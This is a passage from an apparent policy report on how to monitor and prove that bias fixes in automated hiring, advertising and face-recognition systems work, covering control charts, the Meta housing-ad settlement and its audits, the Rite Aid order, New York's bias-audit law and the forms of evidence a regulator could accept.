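That test ends once it reaches a result, but the chain has to keep monitoring. A cumulative-sum control chart, a method from factory quality control, uses the same running total but resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative, so two good years can't offset a failure that begins in the third. If the alarm is set to sound when the total reaches 4, the chart would give a false alarm roughly once every four years and detect a complete failure after about three months on average. Both methods, as described here, assume that group A's pass rate stays at 30%. If the chain has fewer vacancies and passes fewer people from both groups, the alarm may sound even though the gap hasn't changed.

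Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If the chain tests 80 combinations of sex, ethnicity, age band and disability at the 5% level, it should expect about four alarms per check even from a fair tool. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. The National Physical Laboratory decided that its evaluation did not need this correction, and pointed out that stricter limits make real differences easier to miss. Its main table of false matches has six comparisons, so the correction would lower the limit to about 0.8%. The difference between Black women and Black men, which had a probability below 0.1% if only chance were at work, would still count as significant, but the overall difference between women and men, at 2.5%, would not.

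Monitoring should include small groups, because error rates can differ greatly between them. CaraComp cites research in which a leading face recognition system's false matches were 358 times as common among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A workable compromise is to choose a few groups in advance for automatic alarms and treat a surprising result in any other group as a reason to collect more data.

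A check that detects no problem proves little if the sample is small. The Home Office said its replacement algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups for the old software either, although 1.2% of the searches for Black women produced a false match and none of those for White women did. The test included only 60 Black women. The replacement may well be fairer, but anyone relying on the Home Office's statement needs to know how large a difference the test could have detected.

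An alarm is useful only if somebody has to respond. Practitioners at the NIST workshops asked who can act when monitoring finds a problem, and an organisation should answer that before release. The supermarket chain's plan might look like this:

| What the chain checks | Trigger | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, cut-off and instructions, daily | Any change without approval | System administrator | Restore the approved settings that day |
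| Fixed résumé pairs, weekly | A consistent penalty for career gaps | Vendor | Withdraw the update or explain the difference |
| Sample of human reviews, monthly | Recruiters miss more than one in five planted errors | Recruitment manager | Retrain staff and reduce their caseload |
| Selection ratio, pooled over three months | Below 0.78 | Head of recruitment | Investigate within two weeks and read all rejections twice |
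| Selection ratio, pooled over six months | Still below 0.78 | Executive who approved the system | Stop ranking applicants with the tool |

The law may require the chain to stop the system sooner if there is evidence of serious harm. The executive in the last row shouldn't be able to change the 0.78 limit alone, since that would allow the chain to do what the police did.

### Why outcomes can mislead

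Even with plenty of data, the figures may mislead, because the most informative outcomes often arrive late. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and the supermarket chain needs several months to judge a new cashier. Rao and colleagues cite research describing these outcome labels as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. Meanwhile, the organisation has to rely on early signs, such as pass rates.

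Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, so the performance data leaves them out. If the screener wrongly rejects most women with career gaps and passes only the very best, the women it passes will perform very well, and the data will make the tool look excellent.

Blind rereading can fill part of this gap. Suppose 520 applicants from group B passed, of whom 435 were qualified, and experienced recruiters reread a random 400 of the 1,480 rejections. If they judge about 25% of those to be qualified, the tool missed around 365 qualified people, and its true-positive rate is 435 ÷ 800, or 54%. Sampling error alone means the rate could be between 50% and 59%, and the recruiters may share the prejudices that shaped the tool. Interviewing a small random share of rejected applicants would give better evidence, since some would get the job and show what they can do. That takes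 interview time, and doing the same for loans or medical treatment would be much harder to justify.

Past decisions also shape new data. A hiring tool that learns from last year's hires repeats the mistakes made in choosing them. When police arrest someone, they add the person's photo to the database. Someone wrongly arrested after a false match can therefore be falsely matched again unless the police delete the photo. The inspectors found that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

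Monitoring can interfere with the data. If an alarm prompts the chain to read group B's rejections twice, the extra reading will probably raise the pass rate again. If a manager then credits the software and stops the extra reading, the problem will return. One way to avoid this is to record the tool's recommendation separately from the final decision.

Drift can move the ratio even when nobody has changed the software or the way people use it. Suppose the screener passes 40% of applicants for shop jobs and 10% for warehouse jobs, regardless of group, and half of each group applies for each job. The selection ratio is 1. If 70% of group B's applicants later choose warehouse jobs, the group's overall pass rate falls from 25% to 19% and the ratio falls to 0.76, which is low enough for an alarm. Comparing applicants for the same job shows that the tool's treatment of them hasn't changed. The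 chain may still want to ask why more of group B's applicants are choosing the jobs with the lower pass rate.

In face recognition, too, a change in whom the police search for can shift false matches from one group to another without any change in the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory calculated which groups would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70. If police searched for equal numbers of people from each group, Black women would account for 37% of these matches and White men for 4%. If the searches followed arrest figures, the shares would be 9% and 29%.

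Two inexpensive checks help tell these causes apart. If the fixed résumé pairs still score as they did at release, the vendor probably hasn't changed how the tool treats career gaps, so the cause lies with the applicants or the recruiters. The chain can also ask the vendor to keep the old, unfixed version running in the background on new applications. If the old and new versions start giving the same results, the fix is no longer making a difference.

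### What the provider and deployer each lack

Neither organisation can do all of this alone. The vendor knows when the model changed and whether other customers have the same problem. Without that information, the supermarket chain can't tell whether an update caused a drop in the outcomes it sees. The chain knows which groups its applicants belong to, what recruiters decided and how the new cashiers performed. The vendor needs some of this data to check whether its fix got any more women hired, because scores alone don't show that.

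Rao and colleagues found this split throughout the industry. They cite earlier work showing that developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and share what they learn. Law and contracts make sharing harder, because activity logs may contain personal data and vendors may have promised their business customers confidentiality. A vendor also doesn't want its customers to know about a fault that might cost it sales, and an employer may not want to hand over evidence of discrimination.

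Most monitoring doesn't require either side to share individual records. Each month the chain could send the vendor the number of applicants, passes and overrides in each group, broken down by job and software version. The vendor could give notice of updates, supply its own test results and let the chain go back to an earlier version. Very small counts can still identify people, so the chain may have to combine months or groups before sharing them, which hides the groups that are already hardest to monitor.

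Sharing also reduces the sampling problem. If the vendor has 30 customers like the supermarket chain, it can combine data on about 5,000 group B applicants a month. This narrows the interval around a ratio of 0.87 from 0.65–1.15 to about 0.82–0.91, so the vendor could detect a faulty update within a month. It could still miss one employer that had set a harmful cut-off, because the other 29 would outweigh it in the average.

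European standards may eventually make this exchange more routine. The CEN-CENELEC draft covers monitoring how well risk controls work throughout a system's life, including collecting, reviewing and acting on information after release. But the committee wrote it mainly for providers, so a vendor would still need its customers to agree to send the data.

There is much less evidence on how often fixes fail after release. NIST's report lists difficulties, mostly with generative AI, but gives no failure rate. The police database shows that a technical upgrade doesn't necessarily end a bias. After a new algorithm was introduced in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but women still got more false matches than men and performance still varied by race. The later threshold change reduced the bias, but the bias returned within weeks because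 the police chose to reverse the change, which statistical alarms would not have prevented.

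## Evidence that authorities have demanded or accepted so far

US authorities have set different requirements for showing that a company has dealt with bias or harm in an automated system. These range from numerical targets that an outside firm checks every four months to a general instruction to test. The most detailed requirements come from a lawsuit over housing advertisements on Facebook.

### The case against Meta

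In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's owner, under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertisements. The lawsuit challenged three practices, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits, offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and used algorithms to decide which people in the targeted audience would see an ad.

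Nearly six years before the Fair Housing Act case against Meta, ProPublica revealed that housing marketers could exclude African Americans from seeing some Facebook ads. Researchers kept finding problems after Facebook promised to fix them. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled within days. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act, and stopped using its lookalike tool for housing ads.

The third practice was harder to fix because it can happen without any advertiser intending it. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers don't target by sex, age or postcode. If White users click on a landlord's ad more often, the algorithm may show it to more White users, and the landlord may never find out. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct this.

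### How the Variance Reduction System works

The VRS compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who saw this particular ad.

The comparison counts impressions (single showings of an ad), not people. Each eligible user carries a weight equal to the number of ads they saw in those 30 days, so somebody who saw 900 ads counts three times as much as somebody who saw 300. The variance of an ad is then:

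variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible impressions − share of this ad's impressions|

Meta calculates it once for sex and once for race. Here is an invented example for race, using the settlement's four categories:

| | White | Hispanic | African American | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible impressions | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of this ad's impressions | 58% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
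| Difference in points | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The differences add up to 16, and the variance is half of that, 8%. Meta would have to move 8% of the ad's impressions from White users to the others to match the eligible audience.

The system does this by changing bids. Whenever Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction in which each competing ad has a value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a click or other desired action + quality score

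Suppose an advertiser bids $2 to show a housing ad to a user with an estimated 5% chance of clicking, and the ad's quality score is 0.02. The ad's value is 0.12, so it loses to a rival ad worth 0.14. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.3, the value rises to 0.15 and the ad wins. The multiplier can also lower bids for users from a group that is seeing the ad too often.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine learning model chooses whether to raise or lower each bid. The model uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user to predict which change will bring the audiences closer together. It doesn't receive the user's race or sex.

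Meta knows users' sex from their profiles but keeps no record of their race. It estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, and counts a user in a group if the estimated probability is at least 50%. It also adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can use them to identify an individual. Errors in the race estimates usually make a gap look smaller than it is, so the true variance by race may be higher than reported.

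### The targets

The settlement did not originally set the targets. If Meta and the government had failed to agree on them, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court, which gave Meta a reason to offer acceptable targets. They agreed in January 2023, by which time the Justice Department had concluded that the system would substantially reduce the variances.

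Each target was the share of housing ads, called coverage, that had to stay within a given variance limit. The targets rose twice during 2023 and then stayed the same until the settlement ended. The next table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results for May to August 2024. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's figures.

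| Trait and variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also beat a second, slightly lower set of targets, which covered all ads with at least 300 impressions. For example, 83.8% of these ads stayed within the 10% limit for race, against a target of 80.1%.

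Stating the limits as numbers was an advance because anyone with the data could check whether Meta had met them. But a 10% limit on variance can allow a group to be excluded entirely. Suppose African American users account for 10% of an ad's eligible impressions. If Meta never showed them the ad and gave all their impressions to White users, the variance would be exactly 10%, and the ad would count towards the target. This ad would exceed the 5% limit, but 39% of ads were allowed to do so. Even in the milder example above, where the variance is 8%, the selection ratio for African American users compared with White users is 0.60, far below four-fifths.

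The VRS also covers only two of the seven traits on which the lawsuit alleged discrimination, sex and race, and leaves out others such as disability and national origin. It treats sex and race separately, so an ad shown only to White women and Black men could look balanced on both.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and enforcement agencies, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that the goal should not depend on past ad delivery. If Meta has been showing one group fewer ads of every kind, the weighting builds that disparity into the baseline. The weighting has a practical defence, since Meta can't show an ad to people who rarely open the app, but it would be easier to accept if Meta also published the unweighted comparison.

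### What Guidehouse checked

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement included conditions meant to protect the reviewer's independence. It ruled out anyone who had worked for either side on the case, and it required candidates to know about algorithmic fairness and to disclose any other work for either side in the previous five years. If the two sides couldn't agree on a reviewer, the court would choose.

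Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row per housing ad, containing the eligible and actual impressions for each group. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and the coverage, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did the calculations correctly, but not that the counts in the table were right.

Guidehouse had no records of individual users or impressions, so it tested Meta's software on invented data. It created 10 million users, each with a surname and a local area, and 10,000 housing ads. Both companies then drew samples of users, estimated their race and calculated the variance, and Guidehouse compared the results. It found that Meta's sampling behaved like random sampling and that Meta's race estimates agreed with Guidehouse's. This is a useful check on the code, but it can't show whether Meta ran the same code on every real ad.

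The report also lists six observations about what could distort the figures. For instance, the privacy noise could raise coverage in some circumstances, and the results were sensitive to the 50% cut-off for estimating race. Guidehouse accepted that cut-off because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it. That is a fair reason, but the report would have been more informative if it had shown how coverage on real ads changed at other cut-offs.

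Guidehouse did a worst-case calculation for two other problems: samples that were too small and impressions missing from the counts. It treated every seriously affected ad as a failure, and Meta still met all eight targets. The largest drop, from 83.8% to 83.0%, was in race coverage at the 10% limit for ads with at least 300 impressions.

The reviewer checked only what the two sides had defined as success. Imana and colleagues write that the reviewer received no information on costs, ran no ads of its own, and had no means of getting privileged access to Meta's internal data. However, the agreement did let the reviewer request any further information it considered necessary to verify the targets, and the court could settle a dispute. A request for data on how many people each ad reached, or what it cost, would still have been hard to justify, since no target mentioned either.

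If Meta had missed a target, it would at first only have had to explain the likely cause and its remedy. The parties could start a formal dispute only after two misses in a row, and they had to hold talks for at least 60 days before the government could take an alleged violation to court. Meta did not have to stop delivering housing ads in the meantime.

### What an independent audit found

Imana and colleagues, from Princeton University and the University of Southern California, tested the VRS with only the access any advertiser has. They ran the same ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Advertisers must label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

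Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore put only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from others into each audience, so a viewer's region revealed their race. They tested six ads for two traits with three audiences each, making 36 pairs.

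The VRS did reduce variance. In all 18 comparisons by race, variance was above 10% for the unlabelled ad and below 10% for the labelled one. In 15 of them, the labelled ad was below 5%. The comparisons by sex showed less improvement because 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already below 5%. Meta's coverage includes ads that would have been balanced anyway, so it can't show how much of the result the VRS caused.

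These figures are partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated its make-up from the average results of the labelled ads, and those ads will tend to be close to their own average. But Meta's estimates of how many people it had matched to accounts gave almost the same make-up (43% Black, compared with 42% in the ads' results), so the circularity probably didn't create the main finding.

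The benefit to users is more doubtful. With the VRS on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12% higher. For the hair product ad, which Meta otherwise showed mostly to Black users and women, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared in four of six comparisons, so the gap narrowed without either group gaining. The same levelling down appeared in the Austrian employment model.

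The design can't separate the effect of the VRS from other effects the housing label might have. The two versions also had to run on different audiences, and competing advertisers' bids may have differed between them. Small ads in one state may also perform differently from a national campaign. Still, most pairs showed differences in the same direction on both reach and cost.

Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method to find out whether the loss was unavoidable. They split the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the vast majority of comparisons, this method reached more people in every group than the VRS did for the same money. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers don't know their audience's race, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates of race it already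 makes.

Counting impressions can also hide unequal delivery. In the researchers' example, an ad has a variance of zero if 100 men see it once each, one woman sees it 100 times, and the eligible audience is half male and half female. Measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad, would reveal the difference.

The targets also counted every ad equally, regardless of its size. Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in and calculated that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Meta was allowed to miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of larger housing ads, so it could in principle have left most impressions uncorrected, though nothing shows that it did. Guidehouse found slightly better coverage among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than in the wider group, which is mildly reassuring, but an ad with 1,000 impressions is still a small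 campaign.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) says that Meta had voluntarily extended the system to US job and credit ads in October 2023 and would extend it to housing and job ads in Canada within days. No agreed targets applied to these extensions. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, about 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label the figure was 55% to 60%, not far below the 60% to 65% without any label. The test used a single ad on three audiences, but it suggests that the targets made Meta apply the correction more strictly. Austin, a Meta vice president, wrote before the audit and does not discuss the system's effects on reach or cost.

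### The end of court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, after which Meta would no longer be obliged under it to run the VRS, meet the targets or pay for a reviewer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated in November 2025, lists no court filings after January 2023, so as of that update neither side had brought a dispute to the judge or asked for more time.

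The Justice Department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. The department last updated that page in January 2025, before the next report was due. Austin promised in December 2023 that Meta would post future reports on its own page, but that promise was still the page's latest update in July 2026. Neither page has results for the final 22 months of oversight. Later reports may exist, but people looking for housing could not use either page to check whether the fix was still working.

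In 2023 the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, predicted that other regulators would use the targets as benchmarks. It also noted that the targets measured unequal results, although the lawsuit had alleged intentional discrimination as well. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against liability for unequal results concerns employment, not housing, but it makes another federal settlement of this kind less likely for now.

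### The order against Rite Aid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in a December 2023 complaint that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

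Most of the alleged failures involved a lack of checks. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, let staff add blurred photos to the database, trained them poorly, and did not track how often matches were wrong. In one five-day period, one person's photo produced over 900 alerts in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Simple monitoring would have caught this, since no one could plausibly visit that many stores so far apart in five days. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

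Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier. It accepted an order that banned it for five years from using facial recognition for security and required it to delete the photos and any models built from them.

The order set conditions for any other automated system that used data about people's bodies or behaviour for security. Before using one, Rite Aid had to assess the risks to customers and test the system's accuracy, including whether errors disproportionately affected people based on race, sex, age or disability. It had to repeat this at least once a year, train staff, tell customers about the system and investigate their complaints. If it couldn't control the risks, it had to stop using the system.

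These duties address the steps that lead to harm much more directly than Meta's targets do, because they cover the photo, the match, the employee's reaction and the customer's complaint. They set no limit on the number of false matches, so the company must judge whether it has controlled the risk. The order probably never produced evidence about how well such testing works, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years into the ban.

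### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a specific calculation from every employer it covers. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

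For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection ratio. The audit groups people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so it compares Hispanic women with White men, for example. This is more than the federal Guidelines expect. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The second method can miss a serious gap. Suppose an employer interviews only the top 5% of scorers. If half of the women and half of the men score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if nearly everyone in the top 5% is a man. The audit also leaves out age and disability and doesn't check whether qualified people pass. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 complies with the law by publishing that number, although a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

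Few employers publish audthe reports or notices that the law calls for. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which employers largely decide for themselves. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law. The published audits also can't represent the rest, because an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

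In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. In the comptroller's tests of the city's helpline, 75% of calls went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

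The difference between one and 17 is the most informative figure because both counts cover the same employers. Some of the 17 might be exempt, but a complaint system was always poorly suited to this law because few applicants know that software rejected them.

### California's rules and the Earnest settlement

California's employment rules, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. The rules don't require an audit, but if an applicant sues, anti-bias testing or the lack of it is relevant evidence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. Employers must keep the related records for four years.

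The employer's response to the results matters because it can include checking whether a fix worked, which New York's audit leaves out. An employer that found a selection ratio of 0.70, removed the penalty for career gaps and tested again has a much better defence than one that took no action after the first report. A test can also hurt an employer that found a problem and did nothing, so some lawyers will be tempted to advise against testing. The rules partly counter this by making the absence of testing relevant too. They set no pass mark, and how much weight a court will give to a particular test is unsettled.

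In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with Massachusetts, whose attorney general alleged that it had failed to test its models for unequal effects. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A lender could find such a proxy by comparing results with and without it. Earnest also agreed to set up written controls for its models, test them for unfair results and report to the attorney general. As with Rite Aid, the public terms set no numerical threshold for the company's results.

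### Who chose the measure, and who checked it

| Case or rule | Who chose the measure | Who checked it | Did it track harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta and the Justice Department | A reviewer paid by Meta, using Meta's counts | Partly: who saw housing ads, in impressions, but not how many people or whether they found homes |
| Rite Aid | The FTC set the topics; the company would choose the limits | The company, under FTC supervision | Yes in design: false matches and complaints; probably never used |
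| Local Law 144 | New York City | An auditor hired by the employer or vendor; weak city enforcement | Partly: selection rates, but not wrongful rejections |
| California | The employer | A court, if somebody sues | Depends on the test the employer chose |
| Earnest | The company, under terms agreed with the state | The company, reporting to the attorney general | Partly: unequal lending results |

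In every case, the company had a large say in either the measure or the check. Meta's case shows most clearly why that matters. An official reviewer confirmed its figures five times, and they were probably accurate. But the settlement did not cover the number of people reached, and the drop in that number came to light only when outsiders bought 72 ads, for at most $1,440, and measured it.

More independence would not have been enough without a better measure. New York requires auditors to be independent, but they could examine the supermarket chain's résumé screener every year without learning how many qualified women it rejects. The Rite Aid order covered the right harms but let the company decide when they were under control. None of the five required anyone to compare outcomes with and without the fix, although Imana and colleagues did so as ordinary customers.

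## What a regulator could accept as proof

No authority has yet settled what would prove that a bias fix works well enough. A regulator would have to decide which measure counts and who picks it, how large a remaining gap is acceptable, and how long the results must hold. It would also have to decide whether the company must prove that the fix works or the regulator must prove that it doesn't.

The burden of proof can decide a case by itself. Suppose the vendor has removed the career-gap penalty from the supermarket chain's résumé screener, and the chain allows a gap of at most five percentage points between the pass rates of qualified men and qualified women. In a test, 520 of 800 qualified men pass (65%) and 488 of 800 qualified women do (61%). The 95% interval around that four-point gap is:

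0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 800 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 800) = 0.04 ± 0.047

The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about −1 to 9 points. These data can't prove that the gap is below five points or that it is above five, so whichever side has the burden of proof, the chain or the regulator, will fail. With a measured gap of two points, about 2,000 qualified applicants of each sex would put the whole interval below five points. A vendor can collect data on that many applicants from its customers but a small employer can't, which is a good reason to put the burden on the provider. The EU AI Act largely does this by requiring providers to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks.

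### Records of a sound process

A regulator could accept as proof a risk register, a dated test plan, the test results, and a record of the decisions that followed. Officials can check these records without a team of statisticians, and the approach suits both hospitals and banks. It also protects companies that test honestly and get bad results, which matters because a company that expects punishment for every bad result may stop testing.

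But a careful process can still produce a biased system. Amsterdam measured its baseline, reweighted its welfare model and had Deloitte review the project, yet the bias changed direction in the live pilot. The city caught the problem and stopped only because its process included measuring outcomes for real applicants. Committee minutes and staff training certificates would not have revealed the bias. A regulator should therefore give records about as much weight as the outcome tests they contain.

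### Numerical limits

A numerical limit is harder to evade by argument. Everyone knows in advance what counts as failure, and competitors face the same rule. Meta built and ran a correction because it had targets to meet.

Companies will also work towards the number and ignore whatever it leaves out. If a regulator limits only the gap, a company can comply by lowering the pass rate of the group that does better. The regulator should therefore add a floor, for example that no group's pass rate among qualified applicants may fall below its level before the fix. It should also limit how many unqualified applicants pass, since a screener that passes everybody has no gap.

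The harder objection is that no single limit suits both cashier hiring and emergency triage. Regulators could set limits by type of use, but they would need data on what good systems achieve, and few companies publish any. Until regulators have it, any limit will be partly a guess. Companies would still learn more from a provisional limit with a revision date than they did from AIDA.

### Outside audits and tests by the regulator

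Outsiders may look for problems that the company didn't think of or would rather not find. New York's audits show that an independent auditor also needs freedom to choose further tests. The auditor shouldn't depend on the company for its next contract, so a regulator could assign auditors itself and pay them from a levy on companies.

The regulator could also run its own tests, a power that the amendments to AIDA would have given Canada's Commissioner. It might send 1,000 paired applications through an employer's ordinary website without warning, because software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, and researchers noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

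Fake applications waste recruiters' time, though, and they can't show how many qualified people the tool rejects among those who really apply. Estimating that requires the employer's records, and Article 4a's limits on sharing sensitive data could prevent an outside auditor from seeing some of those records. Few regulators could test every system anyway, but random checks on a small share would give the other companies a reason to report their own figures honestly.

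### Assurance cases

An assurance case is an argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "this fix works well enough", into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. Engineers have long used a version called the safety case. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

The method is attractive here because process records, numerical results and audits can all support the same argument, and a reader can see which claims lack evidence. The company can also adapt the claims to its system, which a fixed checklist doesn't allow.

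The danger is that a company writes a persuasive assurance case for a conclusion it has already reached. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Supporters of assurance cases answer that a good one must list the reasons for doubt, and that somebody with no stake in the result must look for flaws in it. This would help, but there is little evidence yet on whether assurance cases reduce bias in hiring or lending.

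The top claim in a short case for the supermarket chain is that, without the career-gap penalty, the screener gives qualified women a fair enough chance for the chain to use it for cashier vacancies over the next year.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty is gone | 200 résumé pairs score the same with and without a gap | The screener may penalise something that goes with gaps, such as an expired certificate | Supported |
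| The fix itself helped women | The selection ratio rose by 0.17 in offices with the fix and 0.10 in the others | Managers, not a lottery, chose the offices | Partly supported |
| The gap among qualified applicants is below five points | Measured gap of four points | The interval runs from −1 to 9 | Not shown |
| Qualified men are no worse off | Their pass rate stayed at 65% | More women now compete with them at interview | Supported for screening only |
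| Recruiters don't undo the fix | They advanced 46 of 50 strong applications planted with low scores | They may have recognised the planted ones | Supported |
| Somebody will notice if the fix fails | An alarm on the three-month selection ratio, and an executive who must respond | A partial failure could go undetected | Partly supported |

The top claim fails for now because the chain can't show that the gap is within the limit it set. The chain could collect more data while recruiters read every application by hand. In a 200-page compliance report, this weakness might have appeared only as one line in an appendix.

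### How a system can look fair on paper

All four kinds of proof depend on figures that somebody chose. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-hacking*, describe how a developer can try many models and select the one with the best fairness score on a particular sample. That score may not hold for people outside the sample. D-hacking is named after p-hacking, the practice of running many analyses and publishing the one that looks significant. A developer can do it deliberately or without realising, as in the earlier example of 20 versions of a fix with the same true gap.

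*Fairness Hacking* (2023), by Meding and Hagendorff, describes how choices in the analysis can make a system look fair. A company can add or drop protected traits until the results look good, or calculate many fairness measures and report only the favourable ones. Five measures, four ways of grouping people and three test periods give 60 results. If each had a 5% chance of looking acceptable by luck, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would is about 95%. Real results overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a company with that many options will often find a favourable result to report.

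| What the company chooses | How the choice can flatter | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | It reports that those who pass are equally qualified, and omits how many qualified people fail | Name the main measure in a plan lodged with the regulator before the test; publish all the error rates |
| Groups | It leaves out disability, or reports women only as a whole | The regulator lists the groups; the company declares any that are too small to test |
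| Data | It tests in a region or season with a small gap | Use the most recent cases, sampled by somebody else |
| Model | It trains 20 versions and submits the best | Disclose how many it tried; test the winner once on data the developer has never had |
| Stopping point | It ends the test after a good week | Fix the sample size or use a sequential test |

The EU AI Act already requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. But the provider chooses those metrics, and if it keeps the only copy of its test plan, an authority may struggle to tell when the provider wrote it. Filing a dated copy elsewhere would make this easier to check and take little effort.

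Searching for less discriminatory alternatives means comparing many models and preferring the one with the smallest gap, which is also how d-hacking happens. Developers should keep searching, since a better model may well exist, but regulators shouldn't accept the chosen model's score on the data used to choose it as proof.

Choosing the measure is harder to police, because honest people disagree about which one is right. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness hacking. A plan lodged before the test would have stopped Northpointe from changing measures afterwards, but it couldn't have settled which measure to use.

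### The EU's route through technical standards

The EU relies on technical standards to fill in what the AI Act leaves open. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, and a committee of experts drafts it. National standards organisations then comment and vote. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

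Once a standard is cited, systems that follow it "are to be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements it covers in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, according to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does something else must show that its own method meets the law. An authority can still challenge a system that follows the standard, but it must explain what is wrong. The content of the standards matters all the more because the vendor of a résumé screener carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside body to approve it.

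Three of them bear most directly on bias. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July; applicable since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May; German public enquiry closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Draft of November |

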